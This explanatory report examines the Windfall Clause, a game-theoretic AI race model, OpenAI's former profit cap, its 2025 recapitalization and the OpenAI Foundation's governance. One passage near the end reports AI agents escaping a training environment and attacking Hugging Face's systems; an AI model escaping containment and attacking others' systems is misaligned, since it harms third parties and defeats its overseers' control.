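Larks, a former equity analyst who posts under that name, argued in a comment on *FHI Report* that paying the charity in shares instead of cash would make little difference. A company that has to issue $1 billion of new shares to a charity can spend $1 billion buying back other shares, which has the same effect as paying the charity in cash. Having a claim ahead of the charity's mainly protects investors when a company goes bankrupt, and a bankrupt company would owe nothing under the Clause anyway. Investors would instead worry about giving up profits if the company did extremely well.

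The Clause could instead apply only to shares that existed when the firm signed. This would protect new investors but be easy to abuse. Larks imagines three founders who sign the Clause and then issue new shares to investors and staff until the original shares make up only 1% of the company. The company then buys back the original shares and is free of the Clause.

The reply, apparently from O'Keefe, reported later advice that a firm should issue a special class of shares when it signs and place them in trust. These shares would have the lowest claim on the company's money and be worth little at first. New investors would know about the shares before buying in, but would still expect a smaller part of a windfall than they could get from a rival firm.

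Larks also worries that the Clause would slow economic growth. A project that earns 20% before tax would earn only 5% after a 25% corporate tax and a 50% payment under the Clause, which is probably too little to attract investors. The reply accepts that the Clause would discourage some innovation but argues that its other benefits probably outweigh the loss.

### A model in which every firm signs

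A signatory would be at no disadvantage if all its competitors signed too. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) study this case in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, using a mathematical model of a race to build AI that transforms society. They find that joining can benefit the firms themselves because it makes the race less dangerous.

Each firm in the model has a capability, c, a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. It chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows development, so the firm's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's s is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing. If there is no disaster, the winner receives 1 and each loser receives 1 − e, where e, called enmity, measures how much firms mind losing. If e is 1, a rival's victory is as bad for a firm as a disaster.

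When firms know each other's capabilities, the leader is only as careful as its lead allows. If it is ahead of the next firm by Δ and the level of enmity is e, it chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

Under the Clause, the winner gives away a share, τ, of its prize. The parameter d measures how much firms dislike the causes that receive the money, on the same scale as e. Because the prize for winning is smaller and the losers value some of the donations, firms act as if their enmity were only e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

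If the firms in the example above pledge half the prize to causes they mostly like (d = 0.2), their effective enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.28, and the leader's safety level rises from 0.4 to 0.72. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.65 despite the donation, and a loser's from 0.2 to 0.47.

Firms could also sign before they know who is ahead. If they pledge the entire prize, no firm has a reason to cut corners, and each has an expected payoff of 1 − d. With two firms, μ = 2 and e = 0.5, each firm's expected payoff without the Clause would be about 0.58, so a full pledge benefits them if d is below about 0.4.

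Bova and colleagues then make the race more dangerous by adding competitors, increasing enmity, reducing μ so that firms' capabilities are closer together, or giving firms more information about each other. Firms generally gain more from signing the clause when the race is more dangerous. With five firms instead of two, the formulas give a limit for d of about 0.67. This exceeds the enmity of 0.5, so firms would sign even if they disliked the chosen causes more than a rival's victory.

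*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* finds that a firm that discovers it is ahead after signing would usually still prefer the Clause to a dangerous race, although it might want to negotiate a smaller pledge. The main exception is a firm so far ahead that it could develop AI with complete safety even without the Clause.

These results depend on generous assumptions. The Clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. The model also assumes that the winner pays what it promised, which Bridge doubts. And the pledges that make the race safe are much larger than those in the 2020 report, whose illustrative formula takes about a tenth of a profit worth 2% of gross world product. In the example above, a pledge of a tenth would raise the leader's safety level only from 0.40 to 0.44. A Clause cheap enough for firms to sign might therefore do little to slow the race.

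The value of d also depends on who chooses the causes. Larks (2023), in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, fears that the chief executive of the winning firm would choose them. A founder who owns 10% of a company has a claim to 10% of its profits. If the company donates half its profits and the founder decides where they go, the founder's personal claim falls to 5%, but the founder also directs the donated 50%. Many technology executives have strong political views, and they might race harder to stop a rival from controlling so much money. Larks suggests that all firms name the same beneficiaries in advance. A commenter replied that the original report already proposes to send the money to bodies outside the firm's control.

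### Who would hand out the money

O'Keefe and colleagues set four criteria for these bodies. Effectiveness means doing as much good as possible with each dollar. Accountability means that managers can't use the money to favour their friends or their own countries. Legitimacy means that everyone has some say, perhaps by voting for the managers or having the right to sue them. The fourth is buy-in from firms, since none of them has to sign.

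These aims can conflict. A dollar usually does the most good in a very poor country, but people elsewhere may object if they receive nothing. Firms may be more willing to sign if they can influence the spending, but this would weaken accountability.

The report sketches three possible funds:

- The Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would employ experts in fields such as public health and economics to give grants to projects with good evidence behind them. Managers could not approve grants that mainly benefited their own countries. The fund's charter would also give an outside party the right to sue managers who misused the money, because government lawyers often have little incentive to do so.
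- The Windfall Trust would have every living person, or perhaps every adult, as an equal beneficiary. It could pay out the money or invest it for future generations. It could also offer to buy the firm or its assets, which would return some of the money to investors.
- The AI for Good Fund would pay teams to use AI for the United Nations' development goals, in areas such as health and infrastructure. Governments, AI firms, development experts and elected representatives could share control of the board that funded these teams.

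The Windfall Trust comes closest to giving people a right to the money, because beneficiaries could sue the trustees. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how anyone would run a trust for all of humanity. The AI for Good Fund is more vulnerable to the critics' charge, because AI firms could help control its spending and a signatory could pay part of what it owed in services.

Splitting the money equally would resemble a worldwide basic income. O'Keefe and colleagues like the simplicity of cash and accept that it reduces poverty, but they wouldn't spend everything this way. They cite the charity evaluator GiveWell, which has found that preventing malaria and deworming children do more good per dollar than cash grants. Recipients are also unlikely to spend enough of the cash on public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they contribute. And equal payments would not give extra help to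 the people who had lost the most because of AI.

### Who has signed

No AI company is publicly known to have signed a Windfall Clause by December 2026. In 2023 Larks knew of no firm that had both signed one, or anything similar, and set up a legally binding trust to receive the money. Bridge had planned to examine the law in seven jurisdictions but shelved the project that year. Among major AI companies, OpenAI came closest to the idea with its former profit cap.

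A nonprofit called the Windfall Trust now works on how to share the gains from AI. It has the same name as one of the report's imagined funds, but it concentrates on research and policy and has no windfall to distribute. Its *Windfall Policy Atlas* collects measures that governments and others could use to respond to AI's effects on the economy, which is a much broader task than persuading companies to sign a contract.

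Anthropic's founders have made personal pledges instead. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that all of the company's co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. These pledges avoid one weakness of the Clause because they cover wealth from a rising share price. At Anthropic's first-day value of $1.75 trillion, a founder with 1% of the company would have owned $17.5 billion in shares and pledged $14 billion.

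A personal pledge covers only that person's shares, however, so the pledges by Anthropic's founders leave out everything that belongs to the other shareholders. Donors can also usually choose the causes and the timing. Some pledges aren't legally binding, such as the Giving Pledge, in which billionaires promise to donate more than half their wealth. The Founders Pledge does legally commit entrepreneurs to donate part of what they make from selling their companies. O'Keefe and colleagues preferred to seek promises from companies rather than individuals, because there are fewer companies to persuade and each promise would cover more of the windfall.

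## How OpenAI's profit cap worked and what replaced it

OpenAI's profit cap, like the Windfall Clause, would have taken money only from a company that succeeded enormously. The Windfall Clause measures that success by a firm's profit relative to the world economy, while OpenAI capped each investor's return at an agreed multiple of their investment. Any profit above the cap was to go to OpenAI's nonprofit. The terms changed several times before OpenAI dropped the cap in 2025.

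### Why a charity took on investors

OpenAI started in 2015 as a charity whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Donors gave it $130.5 million, according to Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from former employees, legal scholars and nonprofit groups.

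By 2018 OpenAI's board had concluded that donations would never pay for the computing power and staff the organization needed. According to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, its 2020 language model GPT-3 took over 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1, released two years earlier. Rivals could also attract researchers with shares, which a charity can't issue.

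An ordinary company would have solved both problems, but its owners would have been entitled to all the profit. Altman thought a company that built AGI might capture a vast part of all future wealth, which he said was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". He later described the 2019 structure as a compromise that offered "some of the benefits of capitalism, but not too much".

The new company, OpenAI LP, was a partnership that the nonprofit controlled. Investors and employees were entitled to a share of its profits, up to a cap. The nonprofit owned whatever remained after everyone else had reached their caps. It also held a capped stake of its own, which it received in exchange for assets it had moved into the company. An independent valuation set the size of that stake.

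Investors had no right to be paid by any particular date. OpenAI warned them that it might never make a profit and could spend all its cash on research. Only directors without a financial stake in the company could vote on payouts. But OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed to investors and staff. On that forecast, nearly all the money would eventually go to the nonprofit.

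### What a $10 million investment could earn

OpenAI capped returns for first-round investors at 100 times their investment. In TechCrunch's example, the cap would affect someone who invested $10 million only after that investment had returned $1 billion.

Suppose the $10 million bought a right to 1% of the company's profits. If OpenAI paid out $50 billion in total over the years, the investor would receive $500 million, and the cap would make no difference. At $100 billion, the investor would reach the $1 billion cap. If the total reached $500 billion, an uncapped 1% share would be worth $5 billion, but the investor would still receive only $1 billion, and the other $4 billion would go to the nonprofit.

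Few investments return 100 times the money put in. An investor who reached the cap after ten years would have earned about 58% a year, or about 26% a year if it took 20 years. TechCrunch reported concern that the new OpenAI would be no different from other AI start-ups. Elon Musk, a co-founder who later sued OpenAI, was asked in court whether capped profits were compatible with its promise to remain a nonprofit. "It depends on how high the cap is," he replied, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026).

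The amount an investor could receive before further profits went to the nonprofit depended on the size of the investment as well as the multiple. An investor who put in $10 million with a cap of 100 times could receive $1 billion, while one who put in $13 billion with a cap of seven times could receive $91 billion.

### How the ceilings changed

OpenAI negotiated a separate cap with each investor and expected later investors to accept lower multiples because they were taking less risk. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in July 2019, was not part of the first round. By 2021 Altman was describing the cap as "single digits now", apparently for new investors. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post that collects these statements, suggests that OpenAI was better described as a company that tended to negotiate caps than as a "capped-profit company".

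Most of what is known about Microsoft's terms comes from leaked documents, which Fortune (2023) described that January as Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion. OpenAI declined to comment, and Microsoft did not respond. Kahn (2023), in *Who's getting the better deal in Microsoft's $10 billion tie-up*, added details from the documents and from people familiar with the deal. Together, the two accounts give this order of payment:

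1. A group that the documents call "first close partners", possibly OpenAI's earliest investors, would get back the money they had put in.
2. Microsoft would take 75% of profits until it had recovered its total investment of $13 billion.
3. Microsoft would then take 49% of profits until it had made $92 billion.
4. Microsoft's shares would then pass to the nonprofit.

Venture capital firms were buying shares from OpenAI's employees at the same time. According to the documents, those firms could receive at most $150 billion.

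Kahn adds the $92 billion to the original $13 billion, for a total of $105 billion, whereas Fortune's first report can be read as including the $13 billion in the $92 billion. Microsoft's ceiling was therefore seven or eight times its investment, depending on the reading, which fits Altman's "single digits". Court evidence has since supported the $92 billion figure. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set that amount as a target return.

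On Kahn's reading, OpenAI needed about $17 billion in profit to repay Microsoft's $13 billion and another $188 billion to bring Microsoft to its cap, or $205 billion in all. Kahn calculated that this would take about a decade even if OpenAI earned $350 million in 2024 and doubled its profit every year, an assumption he called hugely optimistic. At the time, OpenAI expected to have lost more than $508 million in 2022.

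According to a separate leak, the caps on investors' returns would be allowed to rise by 20% a year starting in 2025. The technology news site The Information reported the leak, as The Decoder's *Microsoft to invest ten billion US dollars in OpenAI* (2023) recounted. OpenAI had not acknowledged the change when *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* was published.

If the report was right, the cap was already much weaker. If Microsoft's entire $92 billion ceiling rose by 20% a year, it would reach about $570 billion after ten years and $3.5 trillion after twenty. Slow payouts might then never reach the ceiling, and the nonprofit might never receive the profits above it.

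### Ordinary shares for everyone

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI completed its recapitalization, which exchanged all these capped interests for ordinary shares. The company became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh its stated mission along with shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the Foundation's stake as 26% and Microsoft's as roughly 27%, with current and former employees and other investors holding the other 47%. Every share now has an equal, uncapped claim on the company's growth.

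OpenAI valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company. Fortune put Microsoft's stake at around $135 billion. That was more than Microsoft could have collected under the leaked terms, whether its ceiling was $92 billion or $105 billion. A single 20% increase would have raised the higher ceiling to only $126 billion. Microsoft held this value in shares, not cash, and could profit from any further rise in their price.

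The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to buy shares in the future at a price fixed in advance. It pays off if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the Foundation receives more shares the further the price is above that level. A tenfold rise over 15 years would require average growth of 16.6% a year, and would make the company worth about $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same.

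For example, suppose a warrant covers 100 shares at a fixed price of $10 each. If the market price is $9 when the warrant expires, it is worthless. If the price is $20, the holder could buy $2,000 worth of shares for $1,000, or the company could instead cover the $1,000 difference by giving the holder 50 shares for free. OpenAI says only that the Foundation could receive "significant" extra equity, so outsiders can't do the same calculation for the real warrant.

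The Foundation's tax filing shows that the Foundation held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The $26.8 billion appears to be the warrant. It is an estimate of the right's value at the time, since the Foundation can't know until about 2040 whether it will get any shares.

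Apart from its shareholding, Microsoft receives part of OpenAI's revenue whether or not OpenAI makes a profit. In April 2026 the two companies reportedly limited these payments to a total of $38 billion, saving OpenAI an estimated $97 billion by 2030 (Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* attributes the figures to The Information). All shareholders gain from this limit, including Microsoft. If the whole saving eventually reached shareholders, the Foundation's 26% share would be about $25 billion.

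### Which arrangement would pay the nonprofit more

Let V be all the money that OpenAI ever pays to its owners, and let C be the most that everyone except the nonprofit could receive under the caps. In the simplest version, in which the nonprofit waits until everyone else has reached their ceilings, it receives:

- nothing under the cap if V is less than C
- V − C under the cap if V is more than C
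- 0.26 × V with ordinary shares, leaving out the warrant

The two arrangements pay the nonprofit the same amount when V − C = 0.26V, or V = C/0.74, about 1.35 times C. The nonprofit does better with shares if OpenAI pays out less than this, and better with the cap if it pays out more, because under the cap it would keep all of each extra dollar instead of 26 cents.

The leaked documents allow a first estimate of C, the total that investors could receive under the cap. Microsoft's $92 billion and the venture firms' $150 billion add up to $242 billion, so the nonprofit would have received more under the cap than from its 26% stake once OpenAI had paid out $327 billion in total. If Microsoft's original $13 billion is counted on top of its $92 billion, that threshold rises to about $345 billion.

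The true C was probably higher by 2025, because these figures leave out the first-round investors, employees who kept their shares, everyone who invested later, and any yearly increase in the ceilings. The table therefore also shows the results if the ceilings totaled $1 trillion.

| Total paid out by OpenAI | Nonprofit's money if C is $242 billion | Nonprofit's money if C is $1 trillion | Nonprofit's money with 26% of shares |
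|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $0 | $52 billion |
| $327 billion | $85 billion | $0 | $85 billion |
| $1 trillion | $758 billion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $1.11 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.76 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

Shares therefore give the nonprofit something if OpenAI is only moderately successful, but much less than the cap would have if OpenAI becomes as rich as its founders hoped. The warrant makes up part of that shortfall. But to match the cap at a total payout of $5 trillion, the Foundation would need to own 80% of the company if C were $1 trillion, and 95% if C were $242 billion.

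OpenAI is a long way from any of these totals. EconoTimes reported that its sales were running at about $50 billion a year in November 2026. If OpenAI kept 35% of that as profit, the margin Kahn assumed for 2024, and paid out all of the profit, it would take almost 19 years to reach $327 billion. At its October 2026 rate of profit, Nvidia would take 15 months.

Timing also matters, because the cap paid the nonprofit last. Suppose OpenAI pays out $20 billion a year for 20 years, or $400 billion in total, and C is $242 billion. Under the cap, the nonprofit gets its first money in the thirteenth year and ends up with $158 billion. With 26% of the shares, it gets $5.2 billion every year and ends up with $104 billion. But earlier money is worth more because it can be spent or invested sooner. At an interest rate of 10%, the payments from the shares are worth $44 billion at the start and those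 under the cap $33 billion, so the shares are the better deal in this example even though they pay less in total.

The nonprofit could have received money before then. It held its own capped stake, which could have paid out alongside the other investors' stakes, and it would have taken over Microsoft's shares when Microsoft reached its cap, even if other investors had not yet reached theirs.

Shareholders can also sell their shares before the company pays any dividends. OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a public share offering in June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), and a listing would make selling easier. But a valuation is an estimate of what buyers would pay. The Foundation could not sell $130 billion of shares quickly without pushing down the price, and each share it sells reduces its claim on later profits. Its percentage also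 falls when OpenAI issues new shares. If OpenAI created 10% more shares for new investors, a 26% stake would shrink to 23.6%, though the company would have the new investors' money. Under the old structure, new investors would have raised C instead.

### Whether the exchange was fair

OpenAI's defenders could object that V would not be the same in both cases. If investors had refused to finance a capped company, the business might never have reached the caps, and the nonprofit, which was entitled to everything above them, would have received nothing. If V₀ is the payout with the cap and V₁ is the payout without it, the nonprofit gains from the exchange when 0.26 × V₁ is greater than V₀ − C.

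With C at $242 billion and V₀ at $500 billion, V₁ would have to be at least $992 billion, about twice V₀, for the nonprofit to break even from dropping the cap. If V₀ were $1 trillion, V₁ would have to be about $2.9 trillion, nearly three times as much. If V₀ were below $242 billion, the nonprofit would gain from almost any ordinary shareholding. Whether the exchange was fair therefore depends on how likely OpenAI was to become enormously profitable and how much the cap was holding it back.

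OpenAI's share price gives a rough check on whether the nonprofit got a fair price. If OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025 and everyone with a ceiling could collect at most $242 billion in total, then at least $258 billion belonged to the nonprofit. It received shares worth $130 billion and the warrant. For the shares alone to have been a fair price, the other investors' ceilings would have had to total at least $370 billion. This is quite possible, because the $242 billion leaves out many investors. The investors who set the share price may also have paid it only because they expected the cap to be removed.

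OpenAI's board had the real figures, took advice from independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously. Outsiders have had to rely on leaks from early 2023. The April 2025 letter *Not for Private Gain* urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to ask OpenAI for all its internal estimates of the profits above the cap. Those estimates would help considerably to show whether the nonprofit got a good price.

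### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI made the change mainly because it needed more money than capped investors would provide. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI said its structure did not offer investors or employees "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests". Many potential investors had declined to invest for that reason, and those who did invest had done so on the condition that the structure change soon. Some investors could withdraw from funding commitments, or demand their money back with interest, if OpenAI failed to simplify its finances, according to an OpenAI court filing quoted in Not for Private Gain.

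OpenAI pointed out that Meta planned to spend as much as $65 billion in 2025 and Google $75 billion, and that Musk's company xAI had raised more than $12 billion. It argued that if it fell behind these competitors, companies with no charitable mission might end up controlling AGI.

In May 2025, Altman gave another reason for dropping the cap. He wrote that it had made sense when it looked as if one organisation might dominate AGI, but not in a world with many successful AGI companies, so OpenAI was moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock".

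This argument has some merit. If several companies compete, none may earn enough for its investors to reach their caps, and a nonprofit paid only after that would get nothing. The illustrative Windfall Function has the same weakness, because it raises little from an industry whose profits are split among several companies. But if large profits were so unlikely, investors would have lost little by keeping the cap. They may have disliked its complexity more than its level, as OpenAI suggested, or thought that OpenAI had a real chance of exceeding it.

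Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives" and that its stake would grow with the company. As the example with payments over 20 years shows, the timing matters because a charity that wants to prepare society for AGI has little use for money that comes decades later.

### The objections

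In April 2025, OpenAI was planning to end the nonprofit's control as well as the profit cap. Not for Private Gain argued mostly against ending the nonprofit's control, but it also listed the cap among six safeguards that the plan put at risk. It warned that removing the cap might move a massive amount of wealth from humanity at large to shareholders. Its signatories included ten former OpenAI staff, the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and several professors of corporate law.

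The signatories contrasted the plan with Altman's written testimony to the US Senate two years earlier, in May 2023. He had listed the cap among the features that kept OpenAI focused on its mission, and said that "binding legal commitments" limited the profits of investors and employees. The signatories wanted to know what had changed by September 2024 to make these safeguards obstacles.

They also rejected the argument from competition. OpenAI's purpose was to make sure AGI benefits humanity, and its founders had deliberately accepted some disadvantages to protect it. If OpenAI gave up the features that made it different from its rivals, they argued, the public would have less reason to care whether it won. OpenAI's charter even commits it to stop competing with and start helping another project that shares its values and is close to building AGI.

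OpenAI had promised that the change would create one of the best-resourced nonprofits in history. The letter's signatories replied that the nonprofit was already rich, because it owned the rights to profits above the cap, and that the plan merely exchanged those rights for shares. They were right that OpenAI could not count the full $130 billion as a gain to charity. However, the nonprofit did gain an asset it could sell, which is worth something even if the total value is no higher.

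More than 50 labour and nonprofit organisations in California also appealed to the state's attorney general, accusing OpenAI of allowing charitable assets "to be diverted for private profit", according to KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*. Musk made a similar complaint at the 2026 trial, testifying that the for-profit company had taken most of the nonprofit's value. By then OpenAI was worth more than $850 billion, The Star's *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print'* (2026) reported.

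In reply to a petition from a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations, OpenAI said that its charitable assets were mainly the nonprofit's two stakes in the company, and that these had always served charitable purposes. It also accused its most powerful critics, Musk above all, of spreading a false story to help their own businesses. Business interests may explain Musk's motives, but the accusation doesn't address the objections of the coalition or the former employees, most of whom had no rival company to promote.

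*What OpenAI told California's attorney general*, a critical reading of OpenAI's reply, says the company admitted that oversight by the nonprofit had put investors off. But in the passage about investors who declined, OpenAI blames the unusual form of the equity. If that was the problem, OpenAI could simplify its finances and keep the nonprofit in charge, which is roughly what it did after announcing in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

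In the May announcement, OpenAI also said explicitly that it would remove the caps. In a follow-up letter, several of the original signatories welcomed the retreat on control but considered the details inadequate. They wrote that removing the caps would transfer "potentially extraordinary future wealth" from the public to investors, but they focused on whether OpenAI would still be legally required to put its mission first (Not for Private Gain (2025)). Critics had limited influence and focused most of it on control of the technology. Both attorneys general allowed the recapitalization after winning some concessions, but the cap was still removed.

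### Who could have kept the cap in place

Altman was right when he said in 2023 that the caps were legally binding, since an investor who had received the maximum could not have demanded more. But the parties to a contract can usually agree to change it, and no investor had a reason to defend a limit on its own returns. Only the nonprofit stood to lose money if the caps were lifted, so keeping them depended on its board's willingness to refuse changes.

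OpenAI's board was responsible for the nonprofit's claim to profits above the cap, but it also controlled a company that needed billions of dollars from investors who wanted the cap removed. The board's legal duty was to OpenAI's mission, and a director could sincerely believe that a well-funded OpenAI would serve that mission better than a larger claim on a weaker company. Investors could therefore argue that giving them better terms would serve the mission.

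OpenAI had also left itself room to change the terms. In its 2019 announcement, it committed itself "legally and personally" to the mission but wrote of the structure that "we may update our implementation as the world changes". Lawfare describes OpenAI as having effectively made a deal with California and Delaware to put the public interest above profit, though a deal in those terms does not fix how much money must serve that purpose.

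The cap was easiest to agree to in 2019, when OpenAI had about 100 employees and large profits were far off. In 2025, *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public* listed unlimited returns for investors among the changes that would help the company raise more money. OpenAI removed the cap once investors could seriously imagine returns above it, and before the nonprofit had received any large sum. At the start of 2025, the nonprofit had about $14 million on hand, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

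A separate owner of the money above the cap might have driven a harder bargain. Under the Windfall Clause, the distributor would be an outside body with its own contract and no role in running the company. It could still agree, perhaps wisely, to exchange a claim on distant profits for shares, but the firm would have to offer enough to persuade it. A legislature could instead set the limit through a tax. Investors would then have to lobby to change the law, and could not remove the limit by making its removal a condition of their next investment.

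## Who governs the OpenAI Foundation and what it has given

The October 2025 recapitalization left the OpenAI Foundation in control of the company, with about a quarter of its shares. The Foundation's directors decide how much to give away, when and to whom, so what the public gets from OpenAI's profits now depends largely on them. Most of them are also directors of the company.

### How the Foundation controls the company

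The Foundation controls the company through a special class of stock, called Class N, regardless of how many ordinary shares it owns. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement between the state and OpenAI, sets out what the stock allows. As long as the Foundation holds this stock, only its board can appoint the company's directors, and the board can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell material assets or, with some exceptions, create new shares that can vote for directors.

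The Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board oversees how the company develops and releases its models. It can demand changes or stop a release, even when a model is within the company's own risk thresholds. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and several legal and policy advocates, points out that the nonprofit used to have management-level control of the business and that the mission came before profit in every decision. The mission now comes first only in decisions about safety and security, and not in those about lobbying, for instance. OpenAI also dropped its promise that the nonprofit would govern AGI. But the statement calls the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's December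 2024 plan, which would have left the nonprofit with no more power than any other minority shareholder.

Other shareholders can also remove directors, but only by a two-thirds vote, and they can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carries one vote, the Foundation's 26% stake means about 90% of the remaining shares would have to back a removal the Foundation opposed. Employees and investors other than Microsoft held 47% at the time of the restructuring, so they would have needed Microsoft's votes. The Foundation would also choose the replacement. Even so, Not For Private Gain raises the concern that shareholders could use this power against directors who seem too devoted to the mission. The Foundation's protection will shrink if it sells shares. If its stake fell to 10%, 74% of the other shares would be enough to remove a director.

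### Nine directors with two jobs

The Foundation had eight directors at the time of the restructuring, seven of whom also sat on the company's board. The eighth, Zico Kolter, chairs the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. OpenAI said the overlap would "avoid fragmented governance". In July 2026 two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined only the Foundation's board that September. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors now sit on both boards, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a review that critics published in October 2026.

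The overlap weakens the Foundation's main power, because the people who could dismiss the company's directors are mostly those same directors. Kolter and Christiano would lose a vote nine to two if the other Foundation directors disagreed with them. *Not For Private Gain* says the power to hire and fire would be "effectively meaningless" if the directors who sit on both boards were loyal mainly to the company. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* says the Foundation's directors largely defer to Sam Altman, the company's chief executive.

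Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. This is slightly overstated, since the nonprofit's board fired Altman in November 2023. But he returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted him out left the board, which gives their successors little encouragement to try again.

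The attorneys general of Delaware and California both required OpenAI to appoint, within a year of the restructuring, a second director who served only the Foundation. OpenAI appointed Christiano seven weeks before the deadline. California's text refers to a "current" director, which could mean that someone already on both boards should leave the company's board. OpenAI added a new person instead, and the number of directors on both boards rose from seven to nine over the year. Even the *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement.

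Christiano seems an unlikely choice if OpenAI wanted a quiet board. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that a rapid acceleration in AI could very soon lead to a catastrophic loss of human control, and that he didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He joined the safety committee and asked people to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

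In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a training environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The *OpenAI Report Card* says that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team just before the incident, the fourth safety team it had closed in about two years. It is hard to say whether the safety committee should have stepped in, because a September 2024 board resolution sets out its powers, and OpenAI had not published that resolution when Not For Private Gain asked for it in 2025. Critics also doubt that a few part-time directors can supervise a company with thousands of employees without full-time staff of their own.

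Some directors also have outside business interests. The *OpenAI Report Card* uses evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit to accuse OpenAI of self-dealing. About two months after the agreement with California, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. Altman has stakes worth more than $2 billion in companies that do business with OpenAI. These holdings don't prove that anyone acted improperly, but OpenAI lists D'Angelo as an independent director, and the agreement with California lets the company's own board decide who counts as independent.

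### What the attorneys general can enforce

Members of the public usually can't sue a charity for neglecting its mission, so a state attorney general acts for them. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). That attorney general is elected by a state of about a million people. California's attorney general also supervises the Foundation because it operates and holds assets there.

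Both offices agreed not to oppose the restructuring once OpenAI had accepted their conditions. Besides the rules on control and safety, the California Attorney General obtained these commitments:

- The company will publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.
- Senior people from the company will be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee twice a year.
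- The Foundation can use the company's research, models and staff without charge where it reasonably needs them. If the two disagree about what it needs, the Foundation's board decides.
- Directors who sit on both boards will take yearly training in their separate duties. The company's own compliance officer will help to provide it.
- The Foundation will give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in who controls the company, a change to the mission, a weakening of the Class N stock or a move of either headquarters out of California.

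The notice period gives California time to challenge a proposed change in court, but not the power to veto it. The state can hire experts to examine the change at the Foundation's expense. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco. The agreement ends only if both sides consent, which makes it harder to undo than the profit cap was.

The protection still has limits. The Foundation's board may give up its Class N stock. The company must follow the OpenAI Charter, but Not For Private Gain notes that the charter's promise to help a rival that is close to building AGI isn't legally binding, because OpenAI left it out of the company's certificate of incorporation. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that critics considered the agreement full of holes. The largest hole concerning money is that neither state's published conditions specify how much the Foundation must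 give away.

The attorneys general may prove more active than they were before 2025, when they could investigate OpenAI but did not meet with it regularly. The *OpenAI Report Card* says California has opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident.

### Whether control changed in 2026

Musk tried to have the courts reverse the restructuring. The day after OpenAI completed it, his lawyer, Marc Toberoff, accused the attorneys general of trying to "sanitize" unlawful conduct through a hasty deal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). The word "hasty" fits poorly with Delaware's review, which had taken more than a year and for which the state had hired its own financial adviser, Moelis & Company. California's agreement with OpenAI does not affect anyone's rights in other lawsuits, so Musk's case could continue, and it went to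 trial in 2026. The suit had not undone the restructuring by October 2026, when the *OpenAI Report Card* reviewed the first year of the new arrangement and assumed that the Foundation had formal control.

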